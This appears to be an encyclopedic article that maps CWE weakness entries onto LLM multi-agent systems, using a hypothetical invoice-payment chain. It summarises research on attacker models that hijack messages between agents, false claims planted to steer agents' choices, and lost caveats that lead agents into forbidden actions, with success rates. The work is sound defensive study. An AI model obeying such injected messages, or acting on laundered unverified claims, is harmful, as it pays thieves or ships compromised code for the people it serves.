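# Software weakness classifications applied to LLM agent systems and unverified messages between agents

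## Weakness classifications and LLM agent systems

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the types of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the list with a community of contributors, and security teams use its numbered entries to name the causes of flaws consistently across products and companies. The list dates from 2006, when programs almost always followed steps that a programmer had written in advance. In an LLM agent, by contrast, a large language model (LLM) reads text and chooses an action, which ordinary code then carries out. In many such systems, several agents pass work to one another. Code scanners, vulnerability records and government statistics all use CWE labels, so it matters in practice whether a list developed around conventional programs also describes what goes wrong among agents.

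### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and risk

A common error in web applications shows how these four words differ. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the entry on path traversal, gives the example of a social network that stores each user's profile in a separate file in the folder `/users/cwe/profiles`. When a visitor asks for a profile, the program takes the user name from the web request, appends it to the folder's path and opens the resulting file. It opens `/users/cwe/profiles/alice` for the name `alice`. The program does not check what the name contains, and `..` in a file path means "one folder up".

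The missing check is the *weakness*. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The circumstances matter because the same line would do no harm if the server accepted only names from a fixed list. Once a company ships version 2.3 of a product with that line reachable from the internet, the product has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The vulnerability may then receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of individual vulnerabilities.

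In an *attack*, a person exploits the flaw. Here the attacker sends `../../../etc/passwd` as the user name, so that the path goes up three folders to the root of the disk and then down to the system's password file. MITRE catalogues general methods of attack separately, in CAPEC.

*Risk* depends on the setting. NIST, the American standards institute, describes it in its glossary as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs. The same version of the social network may run on a test machine full of invented profiles and on a public server with a million customers. Both copies have the same weakness and vulnerability, but the risks differ greatly. CWE-22 lists typical consequences and rates the likelihood of exploitation as high, but a particular firm cannot learn from any entry how much it stands to lose.

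An attempted fix can leave the weakness in place. In another CWE-22 example, the program deletes only the first `../` from the input. The attacker's string contains three, and the remaining two are enough to reach the root directory because the files are only two folders deep. MITRE calls a check "missing" if the developer never attempted it and "incorrect" if the developer attempted it but got it wrong. "Improper", the word used in CWE-22's full name, covers both.

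### How CWE is built

CWE grew out of observed cases. Its main precursor, a list called PLOVER, sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into roughly 290 types of weakness and related faults, according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*. The first public draft of CWE followed in March 2006. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses. The rest include *groupings*, which collect weaknesses that share a characteristic, and *views*, which present part or all of the list for a particular purpose.

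MITRE classifies weaknesses at four levels of abstraction, based on how many of five dimensions an entry typically specifies: the faulty behaviour, the resource it acts on, a relevant property of that resource, the technology and the programming language.

| Level | What it pins down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A general theme, as abstract as a mistake can be | CWE-682, Incorrect Calculation |
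| Class | One or two dimensions, usually with no particular language or technology | CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption |
| Base | Two or three dimensions, enough to infer methods of detection and prevention | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Variant | Three to five dimensions, with a link to a certain type of product | CWE-467, Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type |

Parent and child relations connect the levels. CWE-22's parent is the class CWE-706, which covers any name or reference that a program resolves to the wrong thing. Its children are relative path traversal (CWE-23, the `../` trick) and absolute path traversal (CWE-36, where the attacker supplies a full path such as `/usr/local/bin`). A child always describes a narrower mistake than its parent, but it can be at the same level, as here, where CWE-22 and both its children are base weaknesses.

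The relations between weaknesses also depend on the view. The research view places every weakness in a deep tree under ten pillars, while the software development view arranges about 400 of them in two layers. A third view, for databases of published vulnerabilities, has only about 130. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes this view as incomplete by design, so an analyst who uses only that view may miss the entry that fits best.

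Some failures need more than one entry to describe them. In a *chain*, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example, an integer overflow in a size calculation makes a program reserve too little memory, which leads to a buffer overflow. MITRE calls the first weakness primary and the later one resultant. A *composite* needs all its component weaknesses at the same time, so removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the danger. Systems with many cooperating parts create many opportunities for both patterns.

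### Which entries may label a vulnerability

A CVE record may name the CWE entry for the weakness behind the flaw. The organisations that issue CVE numbers, many of them software vendors, often choose this entry themselves. Under MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, they should use a base or variant entry whenever possible, but may use a class if nothing more precise is accurate. Each entry is also labelled Allowed, Allowed with careful review of its notes, Discouraged or Prohibited. CWE-22 is allowed with careful review. MITRE's *CWE-345*, the class for insufficient verification of data authenticity, is Discouraged because it sits directly under a pillar and one of its children may fit better. Groupings are Prohibited because they help people browse and aggregate data but are not weaknesses, according to the notes in MITRE's *SFP Secondary Cluster* (2014), a grouping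 of pointer errors.

The harder part of the guidance concerns the wording of vulnerability descriptions, which often focus on results ("gain privileges") or on who can attack ("unauthenticated remote attacker") instead of identifying a mistake, such as "missing authentication". The same rule applies to agents. "The agent paid the wrong account" describes an outcome, so an analyst who wants to label it must find the condition in the system that let it happen.

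MITRE recognizes that an analyst who has searched thoroughly and found no suitable entry may have found a gap in the list, and the analyst can propose a new entry. An agent failure may therefore match a precise entry, match only a broad class whose use MITRE discourages, or match nothing. A match to a broad class is easy to mistake for a successful classification, but a sufficiently abstract class covers almost anything and gives a developer little to act on.

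### What the labels are for

Developers mostly encounter CWE before any vulnerability exists. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, lists its established uses as static analysis tools, coding guidance, internal review and training. Much of that work concerns in-house software that never receives a CVE number. A static analysis tool examines code without running it. It typically models how data moves through the program and looks for routes from a *source*, where outside input enters, to a *sink*, where the data reaches a file system, a database or another component. In the social network, the source is the user name in the web request and the sink is the command that opens the file. Developers can use the CWE number attached to a finding to see what kind of mistake to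 look for, and buyers can use CWE numbers to compare what vendors claim their tools detect.

For the 2025 edition of its annual Top 25, MITRE scored weaknesses by frequency and severity across about 40,000 CVE records, and path traversal came sixth, according to @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026). CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In an August 2026 review, summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), CISA found that 41.5% of the catalogue's entries map to "stubborn" weaknesses, types that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA uses the figure to urge vendors to remove whole classes of mistake at the source, though its guidance is not binding.

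Counts of this kind depend on accurate labels. Summers sees improvement because the organisation that issues a CVE number, which usually knows the product, now also supplies the label in a growing majority of records. He also reports that people still choose entries by a flaw's impact rather than its cause, and that language models used for labelling sometimes make the same mistake, faster and at scale.

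### The parts of an LLM agent system

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into *tokens*, short strings that are often a word or part of a word, and turns each into a number. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, and the *context* is whatever currently fills it. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

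P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It usually repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. The text added this way is the *model output*.

An agent is such a model inside a loop of ordinary code:

1. The code assembles a context from the operator's standing instructions, the task and a description of each tool that the agent may use.
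2. The model produces output. This may be a final answer or a *tool call*, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it in a format that the code can parse, for instance `find_supplier(number=1182)`.
3. The code runs the tool, using whatever passwords and permissions the operator has given it. The model itself never touches the database or the bank.
4. The code adds the *tool output*, such as a web page or a database row, to the context and returns to the second step.

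Running a model does not change it, so an agent's *memory* is a file or database outside the model. The code stores notes there and copies some of them into later contexts. A *handoff* transfers a task from one agent to another, with some account of the progress so far. The *orchestrator* is the component that assigns work to agents and routes their messages. It can be a fixed program, but it is often a model, in which case the choice of the next agent is model output.

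The formula above represents each token but not who wrote it. The operator's instructions, a stranger's email, a database row and a message from another agent all enter the model as parts of one sequence. Developers insert special tokens to mark where the operator's text or a tool output begins, and they train models to treat the parts differently. But those markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model learns the different treatment from examples, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. The program in the path traversal example held the folder's path and the visitor's input in separate variables until one line joined them. An agent's code may also keep track of where each piece of text came from, but the model receives the pieces already joined.

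### An invoice passes through four components

A hypothetical firm uses three agents and an orchestrator to pay its suppliers. One supplier, Verhoeven Packaging, emails an invoice for 8,400 euros and says its bank details have changed.

The *intake agent* reads the email and extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the new account. It can see the mailbox and nothing else. Its message goes to the orchestrator, which in this firm is a model, and the orchestrator assigns the next step to the *checking agent*. This agent can query the supplier database, where the firm keeps its orders, each supplier's telephone number and account, and notes by its accounts staff. It finds an order for 8,400 euros. It also finds a note from a clerk, who rang Verhoeven on the number already on file and confirmed the new account. The checking agent then writes a handoff message for the *payment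 agent*, the only one of the three with a tool that can transfer money:

```
From:      checking agent
To:        payment agent
Task:      pay invoice VP-2071
Supplier:  Verhoeven Packaging, supplier no. 1182
Amount:    EUR 8,400.00
Account:   NL00 EXMP 0000 0030 71 (new)
Checks:    amount matches order 5520;
           accounts clerk confirmed new account by phone
           on 5 October (note in supplier database)
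Action:    transfer the full amount on 30 October
```

The orchestrator copies the message into the payment agent's context. The payment agent calls its transfer tool with the amount, the account and the date, and the bank pays Verhoeven.

The invoice crosses several trust boundaries on the way, points where data or requests pass between parts that the firm trusts to different degrees.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What changes there |
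|---|---|---|
| Supplier to intake agent | The email and the invoice | Text from outside the firm enters the system |
| Intake agent to checking agent, through the orchestrator | The extracted details | Details from outside reach an agent that can query internal records |
| Checking agent to supplier database and back | A query, then database rows | Records that staff maintain enter a model's context |
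| Checking agent to payment agent, through the orchestrator | The handoff message | The task reaches an agent that can move money |
| Payment agent to bank | The transfer order | A request inside the firm becomes a payment in the firm's name |

MITRE defines *reliance* as a security-relevant assumption that a resource or behaviour has a given property. Reliance can lead to a weakness when nothing guarantees that property. The payment agent, on the receiving side, relies heavily on the handoff message. It has no access to the supplier database, so its only record of the clerk's telephone call is the "Checks" entry, a sentence that the checking agent's model generated after reading the clerk's note. In the payment agent's context, that sentence appears in the same sequence of tokens as the operator's instructions and the account number that first arrived in the supplier's email.

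## Verifying who sent a message between agents

The handoff that reaches the payment agent begins with "From: checking agent". That line is ordinary text, so any program that can send text to the payment agent can write it. Before relying on the message, the receiving code has to establish its *authenticity*, meaning that it comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it since. A fraudster could forge an entire message in the checking agent's name, or change only the account number in a genuine one. CWE has entries for both failures, several dating from 2006.

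### CWE-345, a class that resembles a heading

MITRE defines CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity, as a weakness in which a product "does not sufficiently verify the origin or authenticity of data" and so accepts invalid data. A payment agent that verifies nothing may not meet the second condition if only the checking agent can reach its machine, because it may never receive a forged message.

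The entry's parent is the pillar Protection Mechanism Failure, which MITRE's *CWE-693* divides into three situations. A mechanism is "missing" if the firm has no way to check who sends its handoffs. It is "insufficient" if it stops only some of the attacks it should. For example, if the payment agent accepts anything from the firm's own network, it blocks outsiders but not a hijacked intake agent. A mechanism is "ignored" if the firm uses it elsewhere but a developer left it out of one code path, as when the payment agent verifies every new handoff but skips the check when it retries a payment after a bank error.

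CWE 5.0 still places CWE-345 directly under this pillar, the position that led MITRE to discourage its use as a label. Another difficulty is that the entry's 15 children, as listed in version 4.19 (December 2025), have little in common beyond misplaced trust in data. One is cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Others cover programs that download code without an integrity check and programs that judge an uploaded file by its name. In a maintenance note last edited in 2008, MITRE writes that the entry is in some sense "more like a category" and that the various failures to identify an origin should become separate weaknesses. "Category" is the old name for a grouping, which may not serve as a label at all.

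Analysts still use CWE-345, and 944 records in the public vulnerability database GCVE cite it. One record, from July 2026, covers a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures. The flaw let a single compromised log satisfy a rule that required several logs to agree. In a May 2026 podcast, MITRE staff said that a common labelling problem is choosing entries that are too broad or discouraged. An analyst who files a forged handoff between agents under CWE-345 tells the developer only that the system trusted data it should have checked.

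Four of the child weaknesses (CWE-348, 349, 351 and 1293) concern the choice between sources or kinds of data, and checking the sender does little to prevent them. The child weaknesses that concern origin and integrity are more useful here.

### The invoice system with one check missing

The table shows what follows from each of seven faults if the firm's system otherwise works properly. CWE-306 and CWE-294 belong to the list's authentication branch, and the other five are children of CWE-345.

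| Entry | Missing check | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function | The payment agent accepts a handoff from any program that can connect to it | Anyone on the firm's network can order a transfer | Make every caller prove its identity first |
| CWE-346, Origin Validation Error | The payment agent knows that one of the firm's agents is calling, but relies on the "From" line to tell which | The intake agent, which reads email from strangers, can pass as the checking agent | Compare the caller's proven identity with a list of agents that may order payments |
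| CWE-347, Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature | Handoffs carry a signature that the payment agent's code never verifies | A forged handoff with a meaningless signature leads to a payment | Verify each signature with a key installed in advance |
| CWE-353, Missing Support for Integrity Check | The message format has no field for a check value | The payment agent cannot tell an altered account number from the original | Add a check value to the format and compute it for every message |
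| CWE-354, Improper Validation of Integrity Check Value | The code computes the check value, logs a mismatch and carries on | The altered account receives the money, although the log shows the mismatch | Reject the message on a mismatch |
| CWE-924, Improper Enforcement of Message Integrity During Transmission in a Communication Channel | The link from the orchestrator to the payment agent has no protection against changes | Someone with access to the network replaces the account number on the way | Use an encrypted connection that detects changes |
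| CWE-294, Authentication Bypass by Capture-replay | The payment agent accepts the same genuine handoff twice | A recorded message, sent again, pays the supplier 16,800 euros for one invoice | Reject messages that are old or that the agent has already accepted |

CWE-306 and CWE-346 are the hardest to separate. With CWE-306, the payment agent asks for no identity at all. CWE-346 applies when a product "does not properly verify that the source of data or communication is valid", even though it may well ask for some identity. MITRE's *CWE-346* gives the example of an Android app that deletes a user's data whenever any other app sends it a certain message. MITRE's remedy is to check the message's origin or keep a list of trusted apps.

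The term "origin validation error" comes from a 1995 thesis by Taimur Aslam, where it also covered failures of authentication and authorisation, and programs that run with more privileges than they need. MITRE acknowledges that its entry for the error, CWE-346, overlaps significantly with others, so two careful analysts could label the same forged handoff differently. CWE 5.0 introduced a formal "Overlaps" relation for such cases, but the CWE-346 page does not yet list any entries under it.

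Agent software already appears under this label. An April 2026 record in GCVE's *CWE-346* concerns AgentFlow, which has a web interface on the user's computer for starting agent runs. The interface did not require requests to be in JSON, a common data format. A browser normally checks with the receiving program before letting a page from another site send it JSON, but lets the page send plain text without that check. A malicious page could therefore send requests to AgentFlow through the user's browser. The flaw does not involve a language model, and a developer can fix it without knowing what the agents do.

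GCVE's *CWE-353* describes a product that uses a protocol with no mechanism, such as a checksum, for verifying data during transmission. *CWE-354* covers a product that has check values but fails to validate them or validates them incorrectly. MITRE links the two as peers. Both apply only partly to the firm's problem, because a plain checksum does not stop deliberate fraud. A checksum is a short value *h*(*m*) that anyone can compute from a message *m*. It reveals accidental damage, but a person who changes the account number can compute a new checksum to match.

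To stop that person, the check value has to depend on a secret. In a *message authentication code*, the sender and the receiver share a key *k*, and the sender attaches *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) to the message *m*. In a *digital signature*, the sender computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with a private key *sk*, and anyone with the matching public key *pk* can check it by running Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). The difference matters if all three agents share one key *k*, because a correct code then shows only that one of them wrote the message, not which one. The intake agent could still pass as the checking agent, so the firm would have fixed CWE-353 but not CWE-346.

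The same problem existed before agents. A 2020 record in GCVE's *CWE 353* describes a Diebold Nixdorf cash machine whose deposit unit and main computer exchanged messages without encryption, authentication or an integrity check. Someone with access to the inside of the machine could change the amount that the deposit unit reported. The record's three labels, CWE-353, CWE-306 and CWE-311 (missing encryption), fit because the two components accepted each other's messages, including the deposit amount, without verifying them.

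CWE-924 fits an attack on the network cable, but its remedy is harder to apply when messages pass through an orchestrator. One encrypted connection protects the handoff from the checking agent to the orchestrator, and another protects it from the orchestrator to the payment agent, but the orchestrator itself handles the text unencrypted. In this firm the orchestrator is a model, which could change a digit by mistake while copying. Neither connection would reveal the change, since it happens between transmissions. A signature attached by the checking agent and verified by the payment agent would reveal it, because the signature would no longer match the altered text.

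### A signed handoff

In a signed version of the handoff, the checking agent's code adds four fields and a signature:

```
From:      checking agent
To:        payment agent
Key:       checking-agent-2026
Issued:    2026-10-05 14:02 UTC
Expires:   2026-10-05 14:12 UTC
Nonce:     7f3a91c2e05b4d68
Task:      pay invoice VP-2071
Supplier:  Verhoeven Packaging, supplier no. 1182
Amount:    EUR 8,400.00
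Account:   NL00 EXMP 0000 0030 71 (new)
Checks:    amount matches order 5520;
           accounts clerk confirmed new account by phone
           on 5 October (note in supplier database)
Action:    transfer the full amount on 30 October
Signature: (computed over all the lines above)
```

The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The firm creates a private and a public key for the checking agent. The private key stays with the ordinary code that runs the agent, outside the model's context, because a model can repeat whatever its context contains. The firm installs the public key in the payment agent's settings beforehand.
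2. The checking agent's code writes the fields in a fixed order and format, so that both sides compute over exactly the same bytes *m*. Every field that the payment agent relies on must be inside *m*. If the account number stood outside, a fraudster could change it and leave the signature valid.
3. The code adds a *nonce*, a random value that it uses only once, so that the payment agent can recognise a second copy.
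4. It adds the time of issue and an expiry time. The payment agent then needs to remember each nonce for only ten minutes, since it rejects anything older. The time limit applies to accepting the handoff, and the transfer itself can still wait until 30 October.
5. It names the recipient. Otherwise someone could take a handoff that the checking agent had signed for a test system and deliver it to the live payment agent.
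6. It computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends *m* and *s*.
7. The payment agent's code verifies the message before any of it enters the model's context.

Verification combines several tests. With *N* as the set of nonces already accepted, the code lets the message through only if

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = true, and "To" is the payment agent, and Issued ≤ now ≤ Expires, and Nonce ∉ *N*.

It then adds the nonce to *N* and confirms that the checking agent is allowed to order payments. That last test is the remedy for CWE-346. A valid signature does not replace it, because the intake agent might also have a key and could produce an equally valid signature.

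Programmers have got nearly all of these steps wrong in ordinary software. According to GCVE, versions of Gitsign before 0.8, a tool for signing changes to source code, fetched a log server's public keys from the log server itself. An attacker who had taken over that server could have supplied keys that made invalid signatures look valid. GCVE lists this flaw under CWE-347.

In another case, GCVE describes a login component that checked the signature on each incoming token (a signed statement of who the user is) with whatever algorithm the token specified. Attackers could enter accounts linked to Google without the owners' passwords. The developers fixed the flaw by writing the expected algorithm into the code and rejecting unknown keys. The record cites CWE-345 and CWE-327, the entry for a broken or risky algorithm, but not CWE-347, which seems a natural label.

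A third flaw, also labeled CWE-345, was in a PHP login component. The component had code to check a token's recipient, issuer and expiry time, but never required those fields to be present. According to GCVE, a token with a valid signature could therefore pass without them. The payment agent would have the same flaw if it checked the expiry time only on messages that contained an "Expires" line.

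Using language models makes two precautions necessary. First, the orchestrator must pass on the signed bytes unchanged, because even an accurate summary will fail verification. Second, the code behind the transfer tool should compare the model's values with the verified message and block the payment if they differ. Once verified, the message again becomes part of one sequence of tokens with everything else in the payment agent's context, and the model may copy the account number wrongly or take one from elsewhere in that sequence.

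### What A2A and MCP require

Developers often use a published protocol instead of designing their own message format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to servers that offer tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent send tasks to another. Both specifications change often. The rules described here come from the November 2025 version of MCP and the July 2025 version of A2A (version 0.3).

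MCP makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it over the web should follow the specification's rules, which build on OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons. The server must then check that the client's access token was issued only for that server, which serves the same purpose as checking the "To" field in the signed handoff. A server that runs as a process on the user's machine takes its credentials from its environment instead. Web servers must also check which site a browser request comes from, to guard against the kind of attack that AgentFlow allowed.

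A2A leaves more to the agent's operator. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that describes its abilities and the kinds of login it accepts. The receiving agent must authenticate every request according to its own card, and production systems must use encrypted connections. But the card need not list any login scheme, so an agent open to all callers can still comply with A2A. The publisher may sign the card so that other agents can confirm it is genuine.

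Neither protocol requires a signature on the messages themselves. In the invoice system, the payment agent would learn from the connection that the orchestrator is calling, but not whether the checking agent wrote the text the orchestrator passes on. A firm that wants to confirm who wrote the text has to add something like the signed handoff on top of the protocol.

### Experiments with an attacker between agents

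OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has a separate entry, ASI07, for insecure communication between agents in its list for agent systems. Experiments give some idea of how much damage one unprotected link can do. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) let a simulated attacker control the messages that reach one agent. The attacker could not alter any agent, tool or other link. It knew the task but not which models the agents used or how they were connected.

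The attacker was itself a language model. In each round it read the intercepted messages and its own previous instruction to the victim, judged its progress towards its goal, and wrote a new instruction. In the paper's notation, *Iᵗ* = *A*(*Iᵗ⁻¹*, *Mᵗ*, *G*), where *Iᵗ* is the instruction written in round *t*, *A* the attacking model, *Mᵗ* the messages intercepted in that round and *G* the goal. The victim then answered the other agents in its normal role, so any harm spread through messages the victim had actually written.

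He et al. built their test systems with AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for multi-agent software, and used GPT-4o for the agents and the attacker by default. The agents answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from the MMLU test and wrote short programs for the HumanEval and MBPP tests. One goal of the attacks was to produce a specific wrong result. For the questions, this meant moving the answer four letters along the alphabet, for example from A to E. For the programs, it meant adding a function that scans the names of the user's files. The other goal was to make the whole system refuse to help.

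The team connected the agents in four ways. In a *chain* of three, each agent passed its work to the next. In a *tree*, pairs of agents discussed the task and reported to a parent agent, and the two parents then settled the answer. In the *complete* structure, three agents could all talk to one another, and in the *random* one the connections among four agents changed for each task. These are AutoGen's success rates for the first goal, in per cent:

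| Task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| MMLU physics | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| MBPP | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |

Attacks meant to make the system refuse succeeded 63.8% to 99.3% of the time across both frameworks. On the specific goal, the chain was the most vulnerable structure for the quiz questions. He and colleagues attribute this to messages moving in only one direction, so that whatever the victim passes on affects every later agent. In the complete structure, other agents could notice a changed answer and object. Agents resisted an extra function in a program less, probably because the program still did what the task required. The invoice system is also a chain, but He and colleagues did not test payments.

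Speaking order could undo the benefit of discussion. When the attacker controlled the messages to the third speaker in AutoGen's complete structure instead of the second, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, moving the attack from a child agent to its parent raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. A more persuasive attacker also did better. With the least persuasive of three prompts, the success rate in the tree was only 19.5%. The Camel figures are less reliable because the paper gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete structure in one table but swaps them in two others.

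In MetaGPT, an existing system that writes software by passing work along a chain of agents with roles such as product manager and engineer, the attack produced the unwanted function in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the role attacked and the set of tasks. In ChatDev, another existing system for writing software, the attack always failed against the agents playing chief executive or chief product officer, but succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases against the chief technology officer or the programmer. He and colleagues point out that ChatDev sets the goal and expected output of each phase in advance, which limits what an altered message can achieve. The two vulnerable roles take part directly in the coding phase.

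All these rates apply to an attacker who already controls a link. The team did not break into a network or test any form of signature, so the figures don't measure how often such attacks would succeed in practice. The models are also about two years old, and He and colleagues found that systems with stronger models resisted better.

Within those limits, the older CWE entries describe quite well how an attacker gets in. An attacker who alters messages on an open link exploits CWE-924, and one who sends new instructions in another agent's name exploits CWE-346. Signed messages would stop both attacks if the attacker has no key and the victim's code rejects messages that fail verification. If only the victim's outgoing messages were signed, the attacks would still work. The victim would sign the attacker's wrong answer with its own key, and every later agent would correctly conclude that the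 message came from the victim and that nobody had altered it.

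## Claims that are authentic but unverified

Suppose the firm now signs its handoffs and every agent's code verifies them correctly. A thief breaks into Verhoeven's mailbox and sends the invoice for 8,400 euros with a new account number, adding "Your finance department has already approved the change." Nobody in finance has seen the request, and this time no clerk has called the supplier. The claim then passes through the system in three steps.

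1. The intake agent reports to the checking agent: "the supplier says finance approved the change (not checked)".
2. The checking agent finds the matching order. In the "Checks" field of its own handoff, it shortens the intake agent's report to "finance approved the change".
3. The payment agent's instructions allow a transfer to a new account once finance has approved it. The agent reads the field and calls its transfer tool, and the bank pays the thief.

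Both handoffs carry valid signatures, and nobody has tampered with the firm's network.

### Four questions about a message

| Question | What would settle it | Answer for "finance approved the change" |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The signature and a key installed in advance | The checking agent |
| Did anyone alter it? | The same signature | No |
| Is it true? | Finance's own record of approvals | No, since finance never saw the request |
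| May the sender decide the matter? | The firm's rule on who approves new accounts | No, only finance may |

A claim can be true or false whether or not the person making it has authority. A clerk with no say over accounts may correctly report that finance approved a change, and a finance director with full authority may approve an account that belongs to a thief. Finance's authority lets it make "finance approved the change" true by approving the change, but nobody at the firm can make an account belong to Verhoeven by declaring that it does.

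### From a valid signature to an outsider's claim

Three premises explain how the thief's sentence ended up in a properly signed message.

1. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes.
2. The code that holds the key signs whatever message the model produces, without testing whether its sentences are true.
3. What the model produces can depend on anything in its context, including text from outsiders.

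A validly signed message can therefore carry a claim whose only support is an outsider's word. A firm can make the third premise less likely to hold by limiting what each agent reads. If the checking agent received only the invoice number, the amount and the account, the thief's sentence could not reach its handoff.

For the firm to lose money, the recipient must also act on the claim. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested something close to this step. They showed a model the registry entries of two competing software packages and asked which it would install. Each entry combined fields that the registry controls, such as the date of the last release, with a description written by the publisher. In the attacked version, one publisher added a false sentence to its description, for example that development of the rival package had stopped. The publisher forged nothing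 and gave the model no instruction.

The false sentence led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose the wrong package in all 90 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 66 of 90, although the registry's fields favoured the rival package. Without the sentence, neither model chose the wrong package in any of 180 trials. The attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 trials with a valid signature, compared with all 72 without a signature, and in 36 replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Among thirteen further models, the success rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. Claude Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 10 of 24 trials. Louck and colleagues constructed all these attacks themselves, so the rates don't show how common such claims are in real registries.

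One might object that any program that relays messages has this problem. Mail servers sign outgoing messages for their domain whether or not the contents are true, and nobody considers that a flaw in the server. The objection is right about the gap between authentic and true, which security researchers have long built into their formal languages. As Louck and colleagues recount, a party that hears a statement in DKAL, an authorisation language from 2008, learns only that the speaker said it. A calculus from 1993 gives the extra rule that a listener needs before accepting the statement itself:

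A controls *s* means: if A says *s*, then *s*.

Let φ stand for "finance approved the change". The first two messages then have different forms:

- intake agent says (supplier says φ)
- checking agent says φ

Nobody has given the supplier control over φ, so the first message cannot justify a payment. But the firm may well have told the payment agent to accept whatever the checking agent writes under "Checks", because checking is that agent's job. The payment agent can then derive φ from the second message. The paraphrase removed the inner "says", and the payment agent cannot recover it.

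An ordinary relay would have copied the supplier's sentence into a field for supplier comments, and it would have stayed there no matter how many programs passed it on. A programmer could still write code that sets `approved` to true whenever a comment contains the word "approved", but that code would make the same mistake every time, and a reviewer could find the faulty line. A model may keep "(not checked)" in one run and drop it in the next, and there is no such line to find. People also drop caveats when they repeat hearsay as fact, which is one reason firms use forms that record who approved a payment and when.

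*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a similar promotion in how developers connect tools. If a developer wraps a language model as an "expert" tool, the model's opinion reaches the calling agent by the same route as a database row and gets the same status. The paper treats this as a structural limit of such architectures. That seems too strong, since ordinary code can record which kind of tool produced a result and apply different rules to each kind.

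### How often handoffs lose the caveat

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary handoffs can omit that a claim is unverified, which makes later approval of the action more likely. Doubts about an answer can be lost in the same way, as in an example from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) where a verifier receives a polished answer without the uncertainty that should have led it to ask for clarification.

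In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unresolved conditions, such as a missing approval, survived a handoff. In each invented office task, a reviewing model with the full record first identified the problem correctly. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate model call used it to choose an action without seeing the full policy record. The permissions stayed the same. When the handoff carried the reviewer's finding forward directly, every condition survived and the last model never chose a forbidden action.

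Other kinds of handoff did much worse. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the condition, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve, the figures were 76.7% and 60.8%. How often handoffs weakened or lost the condition was therefore a poor predictor of how often runs ended in a forbidden action. The tasks deliberately put the findings under strain, and the last model was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone, so the rates of forbidden action depend partly on that instruction.

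*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found much lower rates in summaries that agents wrote for their own successors. Across two open-weight models, permissions without support in the record appeared in 0.1% and 1.3% of cases, and unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. The AI readers who confirmed these cases saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the rates exclude any cases the rule missed. Chu also counted only unsupported statements, whereas Sun and colleagues counted omissions as well. Neither study measured how often an ordinary payment handoff would drop "(not checked)".

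### Six candidate entries

Besides the four children of CWE-345 that concern sources and kinds of data, CWE-501 and CWE-807 from elsewhere in MITRE's list might describe the thief's payment.

| Entry | What it covers | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-348, Use of Less Trusted Source | A product has two sources of the same information and uses the one that is less trusted or harder to verify | Fits the checking agent if it could have looked up finance's approvals |
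| CWE-349, Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data | A product accepts untrusted data that arrives with trusted data and treats it as trusted too | Fits the payment agent, except for the word "extraneous" |
| CWE-351, Insufficient Type Distinction | A product does not properly distinguish between types of element, and behaves insecurely as a result | Fits if the firm treats reported and confirmed claims as two types |
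| CWE-1293, Missing Source Correlation of Multiple Independent Data | A product relies on one source, so it cannot detect that an attacker has compromised it | Fits the payment agent's design but not the lost caveat |
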